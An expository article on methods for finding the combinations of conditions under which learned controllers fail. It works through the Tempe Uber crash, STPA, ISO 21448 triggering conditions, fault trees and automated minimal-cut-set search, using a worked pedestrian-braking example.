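# Finding the combinations of conditions under which a learned controller fails

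## Learned controllers and what counts as a failure combination

A learned controller is a control system in which a part trained from data, called the learned component, chooses the commands or supplies the estimates behind them. This component is usually a neural network. Some cars brake for pedestrians this way, and engineers are trying similar designs in aircraft. Such a system may cope with glare, a wet road or a weak radar echo alone, but fail when all three occur together. A failure combination is a set of conditions (faults, surroundings, inputs or earlier errors) that together lead the system to violate a safety property, which is a precise statement of what must never happen. Safety engineers, software testers and specialists in formal proof have all developed methods for finding such combinations in advance, and these methods provide quite different guarantees.

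### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group Volvo XC90 controlled by an experimental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lamp-lit road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a second-by-second record of the accident.

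The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the system labelled her a vehicle. It then changed the label to unknown object and back to vehicle, switched between the two several more times, and then changed it to bicycle, unknown object and bicycle again. The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it took her to be travelling along the next lane. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing if it had steadily labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

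The system did not predict that she would be directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Another design rule then withheld braking for one second, because avoiding the collision required braking harder than 7 m/s². Uber had included this rule because it was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over, but no sound signalled the start of the delay. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. A car slowing at 7 m/s² from 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and only about 22 metres had been left when the delay started. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

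Uber's system disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk with the factory system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. Until about five months earlier, the car had a second operator.

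The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing one. But on the previous lap, some 23 minutes earlier, the same operator had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. An unstable label is also much less dangerous when the factory braking is on or somebody is watching. The combination of these conditions created the danger, and changing either the operator's attention or the factory braking would probably have prevented the death.

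### The closed loop

Errors could build up in this way because a driving system runs as a cycle. Sensors measure the surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into estimates, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". A controller picks a command from the estimates, and the brakes or the steering carry it out. The physical system, here the car and the people around it, moves into a new state, which the sensors then measure. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. The learned component may be in the perception stage, the controller, or both.

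*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle mathematically. The physical state s(t) changes continuously, and the controller runs once every period of length T. At step j it takes the sampled state s(jT) and computes a command, which holds throughout the following period. The set E contains the erroneous states, those that could cause a catastrophe, and the safety property is that the system never enters E. The controller in this model receives the true state, whereas one in a camera-based system receives an estimate that may be wrong.

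The next cycle may correct a wrong estimate before it causes a failure. But the error still changes the command, which changes the motion, which changes what the sensors measure next. A safety assessment therefore has to cover a whole run of the loop.

### An invented car that brakes for pedestrians

As an example, a car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane, who comes into sensor range at 35 metres. Ten times a second, a network labels the current camera image as containing a pedestrian or not, and a radar reports whether anything lies ahead. The controller applies full braking as soon as either the network reports a pedestrian or the radar reports an object, and then keeps braking. The camera and radar share a power supply that the brakes do not depend on. The safety property is that the gap between the car and the pedestrian stays above zero.

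On a dry road the brakes slow this car at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres, which leaves 21 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to spare. If both sensors miss the pedestrian in the first 14 cycles, the car still stops 1.4 metres short (ignoring the small delay before the brakes bite). A fifteenth miss removes that margin. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 24.5 metres, and the car can stop in time after at most seven misses.

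If both sensors miss ten times in a row on the dry road, the car stops 7 metres short of the pedestrian. On the wet road, it stops 10.5 metres short without any misses but hits the pedestrian at about 5 m/s with ten in a row. The ten misses may themselves require a coincidence, such as glare in the camera and a degraded radar. Or the shared power supply may fail, in which case both sensors miss in every cycle and the second sensor doesn't help.

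### Why a learned component is unlike a worn part

A learned controller can fail without anything in it breaking. A network may miss a pedestrian against a low sun, for example, even though it has not changed since its training ended. Traditional functional safety assessment concentrates on faults, things that break or malfunction. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts this with the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. Such a design limit is called a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. The Tempe crash was a case of functional insufficiency. The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system reported no sensor or system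 failure during the trip.

The two kinds of trouble also involve chance differently. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the fact that a frozen network, one that has stopped learning, always gives the same answer to the same input. Its errors are therefore systematic, but it still has a failure probability because the inputs it meets vary randomly. Let p(x) be the probability of input x, and let e(x) be 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The probability of a wrong answer is then the sum of e(x)p(x) over all inputs. The same network can therefore have different error rates in a sunny city and a rainy one.

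Successive errors are not independent either, because successive camera images resemble each other, as Pai points out in work on an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. Suppose the invented car's camera network misses the pedestrian in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion. If low sun causes all of them, and the sun stays low for minutes at a time, the probability is close to one in ten.

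For this reason, it helps to think of a network's errors as occupying regions in the space of possible inputs. The failure region of the whole system is the set of points at which the system fails. Determinism does not guarantee that these regions have a simple shape. The National Academies reproduce a well-known example in which an image classifier labelled a school bus an ostrich after a change to the photograph too slight for the human eye to see. A correct answer on one image is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will be correct on nearly identical images.

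### The missing specification

With ordinary components, engineers break the safety requirement for the whole system into a requirement for each part, then check each part against its own. Clavière and colleagues argue that this procedure fails for neural networks for two reasons. A network's intended behaviour usually exists only as a set of examples, which they call a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification", and training does not guarantee that the network would meet even a complete specification. The National Academies agree that training examples stand in for the written specification, and add that nobody can collect them for every camera image paired with every lidar scan. It is also unclear how to state, as a condition on pixels, that an image contains a car.

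Researchers can write partial specifications. For example, they can require that a slight change to a particular image leave the network's answer unchanged, and they can prove that some networks meet this requirement. The requirement covers only images close to ones that somebody has already labelled.

The safety property of the whole loop is much easier to write down, because "the gap stays above zero" refers to physical positions and needs no definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Clavière and colleagues therefore analyse the complete system and set no separate requirement for the network. Looking at the whole loop also shows that how much an error rate matters depends on what the errors coincide with. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion expected of critical subsystems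 under safety standards. They consider the difference essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. That seems right for the network by itself, but the first figure counts wrong answers per photograph and the second counts failures of a subsystem, and the invented car avoids a collision on a dry road even after 14 wrong answers in a row.

### What can combine

Component faults, such as a dead power supply or a leaking brake line, are the oldest concern. Each part either works or doesn't, so the number of combinations is finite. Engineers reduce them to minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of faults that are enough to cause a given accident.

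Surrounding conditions such as glare, rain or a pedestrian in dark clothes can trigger a failure without breaking any component. Structured lists of triggering conditions are meant to help testers think of them, which is the first difficulty. The conditions soon become too numerous to test every combination, so testers instead cover all pairs or all triples of values (t-way combinations, where t is 2 or 3).

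Input values are the numbers that reach the learned component, such as the brightness of each pixel or a measured distance and speed. They vary continuously, so no list of cases can cover them all. Exhaustive methods analyse the network's arithmetic over whole regions of input at once and identify where its output is unsafe.

A sequence of errors is a combination spread over time, like the series of changing labels in Tempe. Falsification searches for a run of the closed loop that ends in a violation. Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can enter from given starting states. A third approach replaces the network with a table of its measured error frequencies and calculates how often a dangerous sequence will occur.

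The same event can often go under more than one of these headings. A test planner might describe glare as a surrounding condition, someone analysing the network as a patch of bright pixels, and someone simulating the control loop as ten consecutive missed detections. The choice of description largely determines which method applies, and each method may miss a combination that spans several headings, such as a half-failed radar, low sun and a wet road.

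### Finding one failure, listing them all, estimating how often

Testing a system for failures can mean any of three tasks, which the notation in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, such as glare in one cycle and a lost radar echo in the next. Let f(x) be the course of events that a simulator computes from x, and let ψ be the safety property.

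Falsification means finding any single x for which f(x) violates ψ. One concrete run is enough to show that the controller can fail, but it reveals little about other failures. A search on the invented car may soon find the failure on a wet road with ten misses and never find the one involving the power supply.

Listing all failures means describing the whole set of x for which f(x) violates ψ. With continuous conditions this set may be infinite, so it has to be described as regions, unless the conditions are first divided into discrete values. If the set is provably empty, the system is safe within the model. Sampling can rarely prove this. Corso and colleagues note that covering every case by sampling may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs, and they leave proofs of safety to formal verification, which their survey does not cover. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*,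 by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, similarly treats falsification and the estimation of failure probability as based on sampling, and reachability analysis as a formal method.

Estimating how often failures occur means computing the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x follows its real-world distribution p(x). This requires a model of how common each disturbance is, which is not necessary for the other two tasks. Corso and colleagues also describe an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure, which is the x with the largest p(x) among those for which f(x) violates ψ.

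Random simulation can estimate a failure rate closely and still miss the combination that causes the failures. Suppose a combination of conditions causes a collision in one drive out of a million. Ten thousand random simulated drives have a 99 percent chance of missing it and giving an estimated failure rate of zero. A fleet that makes a million drives a day will have such a collision about once a day.

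## Drawing up the list of conditions

A simulator can vary only the conditions somebody has built into it. If the simulation of the invented car includes a low sun and a wet road but no dirt on the radar, no search will find a collision that requires a dirty radar. Engineers therefore need a list of conditions before they can search for combinations, count them or rule them out.

### Working backwards from the accident

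Most older methods of hazard analysis start from parts that can break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the accident and works back through the control loop. STPA assumes that components can interact dangerously even when none of them has failed. One example in the handbook is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. This sensor behaviour was expected, but the software requirements left it out. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces a crash of this kind back from the shutdown command to the computer's incorrect record that the craft was on the ground, then to the touchdown signal and the vibrating legs.

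The analysis has four steps. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. "Brake failure" is a possible cause rather than a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. For the invented car, the loss is death or injury. One hazard is that the gap to a pedestrian in the lane is shorter than the car's stopping distance, which is not yet a loss because the pedestrian may still jump clear. Another is that the car slows too sharply for the traffic behind it. Engineers reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the gap must stay longer than the stopping distance".

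In the second step, engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give, the processes they control and the feedback they receive. Each controller has a process model, its internal record of the state of the world. The invented car's controller gives one command, full braking. The camera network and the radar provide feedback, and the process model has a single entry for whether anything is ahead. The diagram also shows the power supply that both sensors share.

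The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires. The car never brakes for the pedestrian.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The car brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind runs into it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. For a pedestrian who comes into range at 35 metres, braking is too late after 1.5 seconds on a dry road and after 0.75 seconds on a wet one.
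- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car releases its brakes before it has stopped, or stands in the lane long after the pedestrian has left.

The invented controller keeps braking once it has started. This prevents an early release but makes the car more likely to block the lane.

In the fourth step, engineers look for causal scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe control action might occur. They also look for reasons why a correct command might not have its intended effect. If the unsafe action is braking too late, going round the loop of the invented car produces six conditions:

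| Condition | Where it enters the loop | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Camera feedback | The network misses the pedestrian in many successive images |
| Dark clothing | Camera feedback | The network detects the pedestrian late |
| Degraded radar | Radar feedback | The radar does not report the pedestrian |
| Power-supply failure | Camera and radar feedback | Both sensors miss in every cycle |
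| Wet road | Effect of the brakes | The car slows at 4 m/s² instead of 7 m/s² |
| Late appearance | The scene itself | The pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead |

A pedestrian who appears late and a wet road can together cause a collision without any sensor error. The car needs 24.5 metres to stop but has only 20, so it hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s. On a dry road it would stop 6 metres short of the pedestrian. An analyst who asked only how the sensors could fail would have missed both conditions.

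Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, such as fault trees, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more. They helped develop the method, though, and such comparisons leave out any scenarios that every method missed. STPA also relies a good deal on the analyst's knowledge. It leads the analyst to examine the camera feedback, but somebody has to know that a low sun blinds cameras. The weak points of a trained network are harder to identify, because they can't be found in a design document.

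### Triggering conditions in the car industry's standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers driving functions that depend on complex sensors and processing for information about the vehicle's surroundings. Another series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. The failed power supply in the table falls under ISO 26262, and the other five conditions under ISO 21448.

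ISO (2022) divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers asked for. The invented car has both, because its network cannot handle a low sun and its specification allows it to pass parked vans at 14 m/s on a wet road.

In ISO's example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the poor recognition is the insufficiency. Engineers call a condition a potential triggering condition until they have established that it can have such an effect.

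The standard also defines a multiple-point functional insufficiency, a weakness that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with insufficiencies of other elements. The invented network's trouble with a low sun is an example, because a working radar makes up for it. ISO gives the example of a car with a motorway assistant and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one triggering condition sends the car along a wrong path, another stops the camera from noticing inattention, and the driver is in fact inattentive.

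ISO classifies the inattention as indirect misuse rather than a triggering condition, because it cannot cause the wrong path and only removes a chance to correct it. The operator's phone use in Tempe had the same effect, so a list restricted to triggering conditions would omit one of the conditions that mattered most in that accident.

ISO 21448 sorts whole scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous ones, area 3 unknown hazardous ones and area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Listing every condition does not make every scenario known. Engineers may have studied wet roads and late appearances for years, but if nobody has examined the two together, their combination is still in area 3 if it is hazardous.

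ISO has addressed AI in road vehicles in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by AI elements through inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, and focuses mainly on machine learning. ISO's draft describes a framework for the whole life cycle, including the quality and completeness of training data, testing, and the evidence needed for a safety argument. The attention to data gives engineers another use for a list of conditions. If low sun is on the list, they can check whether the training images contain enough of it.

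ISO 21448 (June 2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) are both still in their first editions. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### How engineers identify triggering conditions in practice

No single procedure dominates. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) examined 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. They treat the identification of triggering conditions as part of hazard analysis and scenario design. Some of the papers apply STPA, and one group adapts fault trees to include functional insufficiencies. Others build Bayesian networks, which link triggering conditions to sensor limits through probabilities, or use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine test scenarios and keep the most dangerous.

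Many of these methods still depend on experts. Patel and colleagues note that this makes results vary. They add that one of the Bayesian methods needs expert knowledge and real-world data that may not exist for every driving scenario. Accident records can supply conditions without anyone having to imagine them, but the German database that some researchers use may not represent other countries. The review also found no unified criteria for evaluating safety measures under ISO 21448. It compares the strengths and difficulties of the methods but does not rank them by how many real triggering conditions they find.

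The National Academies suggest checking expert judgement by having several teams draw up requirements independently. They regard close agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. For a list of conditions, disagreement may be more useful, because it can reveal a condition that all but one team missed. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have similar training and experience, since they may all overlook the same thing.

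### Edge cases proposed by language models

Suggestions can also come from language models. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses two of them to test a simulated robot. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in ascending order without hitting obstacles. It learned to navigate by trial and error, and its lidar does not cover the area behind it.

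Two language models running on a single laptop produce the scenarios. The first receives descriptions of the room, the robot and its safety requirements, and writes four scenarios at a time, each consisting of coordinates and a short text. The second criticises each scenario, the first revises it, and a simulator runs it 50 times. If the robot completes 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or visits less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that scenario. Otherwise it receives summaries of recent scenarios and an instruction to write something different.

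The researchers generated 512 scenarios in this way and compared them with two sets of 512 random layouts, one with 1 to 10 obstacles per room and the other with 5 to 10. The robot ran 50 times in each scenario, for a total of 25,600 runs per set. It completed 82.0 and 79.6 percent of its runs in the two random sets. In the language models' scenarios, it completed fewer runs and collided more often. The worst of these scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. Over 50 runs there, the robot collided 89 times, ran out of time in 15 runs and visited a wrong tile in 7.

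Hodge and colleagues then grouped the scenarios by themes in their text descriptions and mapped two layouts to triggering conditions. Dense clusters near the start appear to make the robot's planning oscillate until time runs out. Obstacles that block access to a tile force the robot to reverse, and it then hits things that its lidar cannot detect.

The comparison probably overstates the language models' skill. They usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles, whereas the random layouts were often emptier. Crowded rooms are harder, so crowding may explain some of the difference. Random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles in every room would have separated the effect of crowding from that of placement.

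The mapping to triggering conditions is even weaker, because the text describes the intended design of the first model's scenarios and may not explain why the robot failed. In one scenario, the obstacles were supposed to block the most direct routes, yet the robot had no collisions, timeouts or wrong tiles in 50 runs. Another scenario was described as having fewer obstacles near the centre to make navigation easier, but it was among the three worst. Logs of the robot's movements could have helped to identify the causes, but the researchers did not keep them.

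They had also decided in advance that scenarios could vary only in their obstacles and tiles, so a language model could not propose a dark room or a slippery floor. The experiment's additions to the list were names for patterns that no single coordinate expresses, such as "a dense cluster near the start".

### Is fog one condition or several?

Conversely, a single familiar name, such as fog, may cover several conditions. It lowers the contrast of camera images, shortens the distance at which a pedestrian becomes visible, and often comes with a wet road. ISO's definition allows for several conditions that together lead to hazardous behaviour, so it does not specify how finely to divide them.

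The invented car shows why the division matters. Suppose that its radar is degraded and reports nothing, and that fog prevents the network from detecting the pedestrian until the car is close. From then on the network detects the pedestrian in every image. The outcome depends on the detection distance and the road:

| Detection distance in fog | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres | Stops 11 metres short | Stops 0.5 metres short |
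| 20 metres | Stops 6 metres short | Hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s |
| 12 metres | Hits the pedestrian at about 5 m/s | Hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s |

A tester who lists fog as one condition also has to choose a detection distance and a road surface, perhaps by accepting a simulator's default setting. Suppose the default is a detection distance of 20 metres and a dry road. The car then passes the test that combines fog with a degraded radar, and collides only when the road is also wet. A plan that covers every pair of conditions might not include a test with all three.

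If the default setting also wets the road, the same collision appears with only two conditions, fog and a degraded radar. This makes the collision easier to find but harder to understand, because no test can show that a dry road would have saved the pedestrian. The tester may also conclude that the danger is limited to fog, although the car could detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at the same distance at night and hit them on a wet road.

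The choice of values can also hide a combination. If "fog" means visibility of 25 metres, the car never hits the pedestrian. At 12 metres, it hits the pedestrian whether the road is wet or dry. At 20 metres, it does so only on a wet road, so only this setting shows that the collision depends on fog and a wet road together.

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so conditions should not be divided as finely as possible. A reasonable rule, based on the control structure, is to separate effects that enter the loop at different places and can occur without each other. By this rule, fog is two conditions for the invented car, a short detection distance and a wet road, and the wet road is already on the list. The controller keeps braking after the first detection, so contrast matters only through the distance at which that detection occurs and does not need its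 own entry. If the controller released the brakes whenever the network stopped detecting the pedestrian, low contrast could also cause trouble after the first detection and would need a separate entry.

Engineers who test the network itself need a finer list. Fog and dark clothing both shorten the detection distance, but a network may work in either condition alone and fail when they occur together. Merging them into one condition would make that combination impossible to find.

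Conditions that engineers have separated may still occur together. Suppose the road is wet on 20 percent of drives and the detection distance is short on 5 percent. If the two were independent, they would coincide on 1 percent of drives. If fog causes every short detection distance and always wets the road, they coincide on 5 percent. A simulator that only lowers contrast and reduces grip may leave out other effects of real fog, such as glare from the car's own headlights scattering back into the camera. Tests with recordings made in real fog are therefore still useful after engineers have split fog into separate conditions.

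## Minimal cut sets: the smallest combinations of failures

Even a good list of conditions does not show which combinations are enough to cause an accident. For parts that either work or fail, engineers usually find these combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that links one unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the method to Bell Labs, which used it around 1960 to study a ballistic missile.

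### From the tree to the minimal cut sets

The unwanted event is the top event. The basic events, at the bottom of the tree, are failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do.

For the invented car, the top event is a collision with the pedestrian. There are four basic events: the brakes fail (B), the sensors' power supply fails (P), the camera network misses the pedestrian (C) and the radar misses the pedestrian (R). A miss means that the sensor reports nothing until it is too late to stop, so the tree treats a series of wrong outputs as one event.

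The car hits the pedestrian if its brakes fail or if neither sensor gives a warning in time. The camera gives no warning if the network misses or the power is off, and the radar gives none if it misses or the power is off. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

collision = B ∨ ((C ∨ P) ∧ (R ∨ P))

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is a minimal cut set if no smaller set inside it is also a cut set. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, works through a standard way of finding them, which starts at the top and replaces each gate by the events below it. Events below an AND gate go into the same row of a table, and events below an OR gate go into separate rows. For the invented car, this produces five rows: {B}, {C, R}, {C, P}, {P, R} and {P}. Since P alone is enough, {C, P} and {P, R} are not minimal, and three minimal cut sets remain:

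- {B}: the brakes fail.
- {P}: the power supply fails.
- {C, R}: the camera network and the radar both miss the pedestrian.

The four basic events can combine in 16 ways, of which 13 cause a collision. Each of those 13 combinations contains at least one of the three minimal cut sets, so the three sets describe them all. The cut set {P} also shows a weakness in the design, because P alone causes a collision even though the car has two sensors.

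Minimal cut sets describe what could cause an accident, which can differ from what did cause one. Suppose the power supply fails while glare is blinding the camera and the radar is too degraded to detect anything. Both {P} and {C, R} have then occurred, so a working power supply would not have saved the pedestrian. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) apply three formal definitions of causation to such cases and prove that, under two of them, every member of every minimal cut set that occurred is a cause. An investigator using either of those two would list the power failure, the camera's miss and the radar's miss, which seems right if the aim is to prevent the next accident.

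### From failure rates to a collision rate

Suppose in each encounter with a pedestrian, the brakes and the power supply each have a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of failing. The network has a 0.01 chance of missing the pedestrian, and the radar a 0.001 chance. If the failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. For {C, R} this is 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. Adding the probabilities of the three minimal cut sets gives 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one collision in 83,000 encounters.

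The sum counts an encounter twice if two cut sets occur in it. This hardly matters here, but the error grows as failures become more common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each. The sum is 1, whereas the true probability of at least one occurring is 0.65.

Assuming independence can also cause a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose it rains during 10 percent of encounters, and the chance of a miss then rises to 0.08 for the network and 0.008 for the radar. Part of this increase may occur because fewer wrong answers in a row are enough for a miss on a wet road. If the overall averages are still 0.01 and 0.001, the chances in dry weather must be about 0.0022 and 0.00022.

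| Weather | Share of encounters | Network misses | Radar misses | Chance of this weather and a joint miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dry | 0.9 | 0.0022 | 0.00022 | 0.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All encounters | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Joint misses are now more than six times as common as before, and over 99 percent of them happen in the rain. The collision rate rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 15,000 encounters. But the minimal cut sets have not changed, and engineers who tested the sensors separately would still measure average miss rates of 0.01 for the camera and 0.001 for the radar.

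The joint miss rate could be even higher than in the rain case. Two events can't coincide more often than the rarer of them occurs, so the rate could be as high as 0.001, a hundred times the rate for independent misses. An engineer who knows only the two average miss rates can't rule this out.

### Common causes

Rain is a common cause, a circumstance that makes several failures more likely at once. The failure of the power supply is also a common cause, and it disables both sensors with certainty. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that analysts add a cause that makes failures certain to a fault tree as a basic event and combine it, through an OR gate, with each failure it can produce. The tree for the invented car treats P this way.

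The same treatment does not work for rain, because it would make {rain} a minimal cut set and the tree would predict a collision in one encounter out of ten. The analyst can instead define the events "network misses in rain" and "radar misses in rain", which matter only when it rains. The minimal cut set {rain, network misses in rain, radar misses in rain} then has the correct probability, 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.008. But low sun, fog and dirt would each need further events, and the tree would soon become unwieldy.

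A Bayesian network is often more convenient than a fault tree, because it can contain a separate table of miss rates for each kind of weather. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes fault trees for early indications of risk and Bayesian networks for validation. It also warns that influences shared by parallel components can make redundancy less effective.

Neither diagram can reveal a common cause that nobody has put into it. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that software cannot find such causes from the fault tree alone. Experts have to check whether several members of a cut set are vulnerable to the same thing. VDA (2025), a volume of methods from the German car industry, likewise describes fault tree analysis and common cause analysis separately. The minimal cut sets narrow this search. For the invented car, the experts need to check only {C, R}, because the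 other two sets have a single member each.

### Finding the sets automatically

To draw a fault tree, an analyst must already understand how failures spread through the system. A solver can work this out from a model of the system instead. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, use a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a finite model. The method has five steps:

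1. Add a yes-or-no variable to the model for each fault. It starts at "no" and changes permanently to "yes" when the fault occurs.
2. Ask the solver for a run that violates the safety property. The faults that occur in this run form a cut set.
3. Ask whether some smaller selection of these faults can also lead to a violation. If so, switch to the smaller set and ask again, until the set is minimal.
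4. Record the minimal cut set and exclude every run that contains all of its faults. This also excludes all larger sets that contain it.
5. Return to the second step, and stop when the solver proves that no failing run remains.

On the invented car, the first failing run might contain P, C and R. The power failure alone is enough, so the program records {P} and excludes all runs with a power failure. The next run might contain B and C. B alone is enough, so the program records {B} and excludes all runs that contain it. A third contains C and R, and neither is enough alone, so the program records {C, R}. In all remaining runs, the brakes and the power supply work and at most one sensor misses. The solver proves that none of these runs ends in a collision, so the list is complete for this model.

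Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay tested their program on a model of the Airbus A320's hydraulics with 11 possible faults. The safety property was that once all three hydraulic systems are running, at least two of them keep running. The program found five pairs, ten triples and six sets of four, for a total of 21 minimal cut sets, and no single fault was enough to violate the property. The failure of the ram air turbine, a small emergency windmill, appears in none of the 21 sets, so no combination needs it to violate the property.

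The search took 65 minutes on a laptop when the program accepted failing runs of any size and then shrank them, but only 13 minutes when it looked for sets of one fault, then two, then three. Every set found in this order is minimal, because the program has already excluded all the smaller ones. A variant that accepted the first failing run it reached sometimes returned nine faults of which only two mattered. A failing run that hasn't been shrunk therefore proves that a failure is possible, but it can be a poor explanation of that failure.

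xSAP, a tool from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, automates more of this work. Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015), in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, describe how engineers supply a model of the system without faults and choose faults from a library. A signal may stick at one value, for example, or ramp down, and the fault may be permanent or sporadic. xSAP inserts the faults into the model, finds the minimal cut sets and arranges them in a fault tree. The European Space Agency has funded several projects that use the tool, and Boeing has evaluated it on a case study of industrial size.

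Engineers can also specify common causes in xSAP. In the developers' example, an engine bursts and its debris damages several parts of an aircraft, all at once or one after another. When xSAP calculates probabilities, it treats all faults as independent except those that the engineer has linked to a common cause. It would therefore give the optimistic figure for the invented car unless the engineer had specified rain as a common cause.

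### When no fault is needed

A solver chooses the environmental conditions as well as the faults. Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, notes that the faults in a minimal cut set may lead to the top event only under certain environmental conditions. This is a particular problem for a system such as the braking car, which can reach the top event without any fault.

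Suppose the model allows the pedestrian to step out 20 metres ahead on a wet road, which is too close for the car to stop. The solver then finds a collision in which every part works, so the minimal cut set is the empty set. Since every other set contains the empty set, the search stops at once, and the engineers learn nothing about the brakes, the power supply or the sensors.

Analysts can give wet roads and late pedestrians their own yes-or-no variables, as if they were faults. This is better than removing them from the model, which would make the analysis ignore real dangers. The search then returns {wet road, late appearance} alongside the three earlier sets. The method can cover many of the triggering conditions from the previous section this way, if someone first reduces each one to a yes or no.

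### How many sets there can be

The list of minimal cut sets can be very long. If a system has 20 sensors and fails when any 10 of them fail, each of the 184,756 possible groups of 10 is a minimal cut set. This is the largest number possible with 20 faults, because no minimal cut set can contain another. With 30 faults, the maximum exceeds 155 million.

Real systems usually have far fewer, and the effort depends partly on how many there are. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) uses a similar loop to find which assumptions a security protocol needs, such as a key remaining secret. In fault-tree terms, the loop picks a set of parts that must keep working and checks whether an accident is still possible. If it is, the accident reveals a new cut set, and the loop tries a different set of parts.

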